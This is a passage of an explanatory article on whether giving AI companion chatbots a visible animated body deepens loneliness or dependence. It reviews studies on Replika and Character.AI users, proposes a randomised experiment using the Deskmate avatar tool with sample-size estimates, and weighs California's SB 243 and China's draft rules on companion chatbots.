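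To show that augmented reality strengthens an effect, researchers have to compare two differences. In an invented example, empathy raises closeness from 4.0 to 5.0 in the text groups and from 4.2 to 5.8 in the augmented-reality groups. The gains are 1.0 and 1.6, so augmented reality adds 0.6 points. This estimate is less precise than a comparison of two groups, because it combines the errors in four averages. With about 88 students per group and a standard deviation of 1 point, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an added effect of 0.6 points. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, or overestimated one it detected.

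The students were only predicting the effect, whatever its size. The headlines refer to damaged relationships, but nobody in the experiments lost touch with a friend. Students may have applied the common belief that immersive technology isolates people. Predictions about companions can also be wrong. In De Freitas's 15-minute experiment, the chatbot relieved loneliness more than people had expected.

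Gupta and colleagues also collected public comments from real Replika users, one of whom reported having hardly any time left for friends. This suggests that Replika displaces time with friends for some people, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether Replika's 3D body contributes to it.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people to use the same companion for several months, either with or without a visible figure. Researchers would measure attachment, loneliness and time spent with other people throughout. Comparing Ani with Grok's ordinary voice mode wouldn't isolate the effect of the figure, because the two also differ in personality and rewards.

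Until recently, researchers who wanted to vary only the figure usually had to build their own agent, which might converse less well than the products people use. Hamada and Gu's tool, Deskmate, avoids this problem by adding a figure to an unchanged commercial voice AI. It takes the sound that the service plays in a browser tab, measures features such as loudness and turns them into mouth movements and expressions. In October 2026, the same program worked with both ChatGPT and Grok. Two open-source tools, Persona and AVATAR, also animate a figure from a voice AI's sound. Deskmate has an online version that assigns participants to a condition and collects their questionnaires, so they would not need to come to a laboratory.

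The study would still have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.2 between two groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each group at the end. If half dropped out, as in the MIT avatar experiment, they would need to start with about 780 per group. Three groups (voice alone, a still figure and a moving figure) would require around 2,350 people, not many more than the 2,028 who began the Kirk trial.

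Deskmate doesn't use the microphone, so its figure responds to the AI's voice but not to the user's. It can't nod or look concerned while someone is confiding in it, which may be when a companion's body matters most. If the study found no effect, a more attentive figure might still have one.

A company could also update its voice service halfway through a study. The comparison would stay fair because both groups would get the update at the same time, but the result would apply to a mix of two versions of the product. Researchers could give half of the users a new figure after several months to test how people react when only their companion's appearance changes, which the Replika update could not show. Studying a figure on a monitor would not show what happens when the companion seems to be in the room.

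### Dependence and the rules on human-like AI

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for signs of "emotional overreliance", a concept close to emotional dependence, in 114 conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI donated. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They coded evidence of harm separately and found it in 10.5% of the conversations. Harm that users never mentioned to the chatbot wouldn't appear in the transcripts. The researchers also excluded conversations that were entirely role-play, which may be common with characters like Ani.

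California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. A company that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require a reminder to any user after two hours of continuous use. Companies would also have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, and they could not design services to replace social contact. The evidence supports the concern that some users become dependent. Both sets of rules treat long sessions as a warning sign, but time alone is a poor way to identify dependent users, since people who spend the same hours with an agent can use it very differently. Reminders that the chatbot is not human may also do little for users who already know this and are attached anyway. The Chinese approach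 of looking for signs of dependence fits the evidence better, although Nguyen and colleagues found that such signs often appear without visible harm. No study yet shows whether a lifelike body makes dependence more likely, so there is no good basis for stricter time limits on companions that have one.
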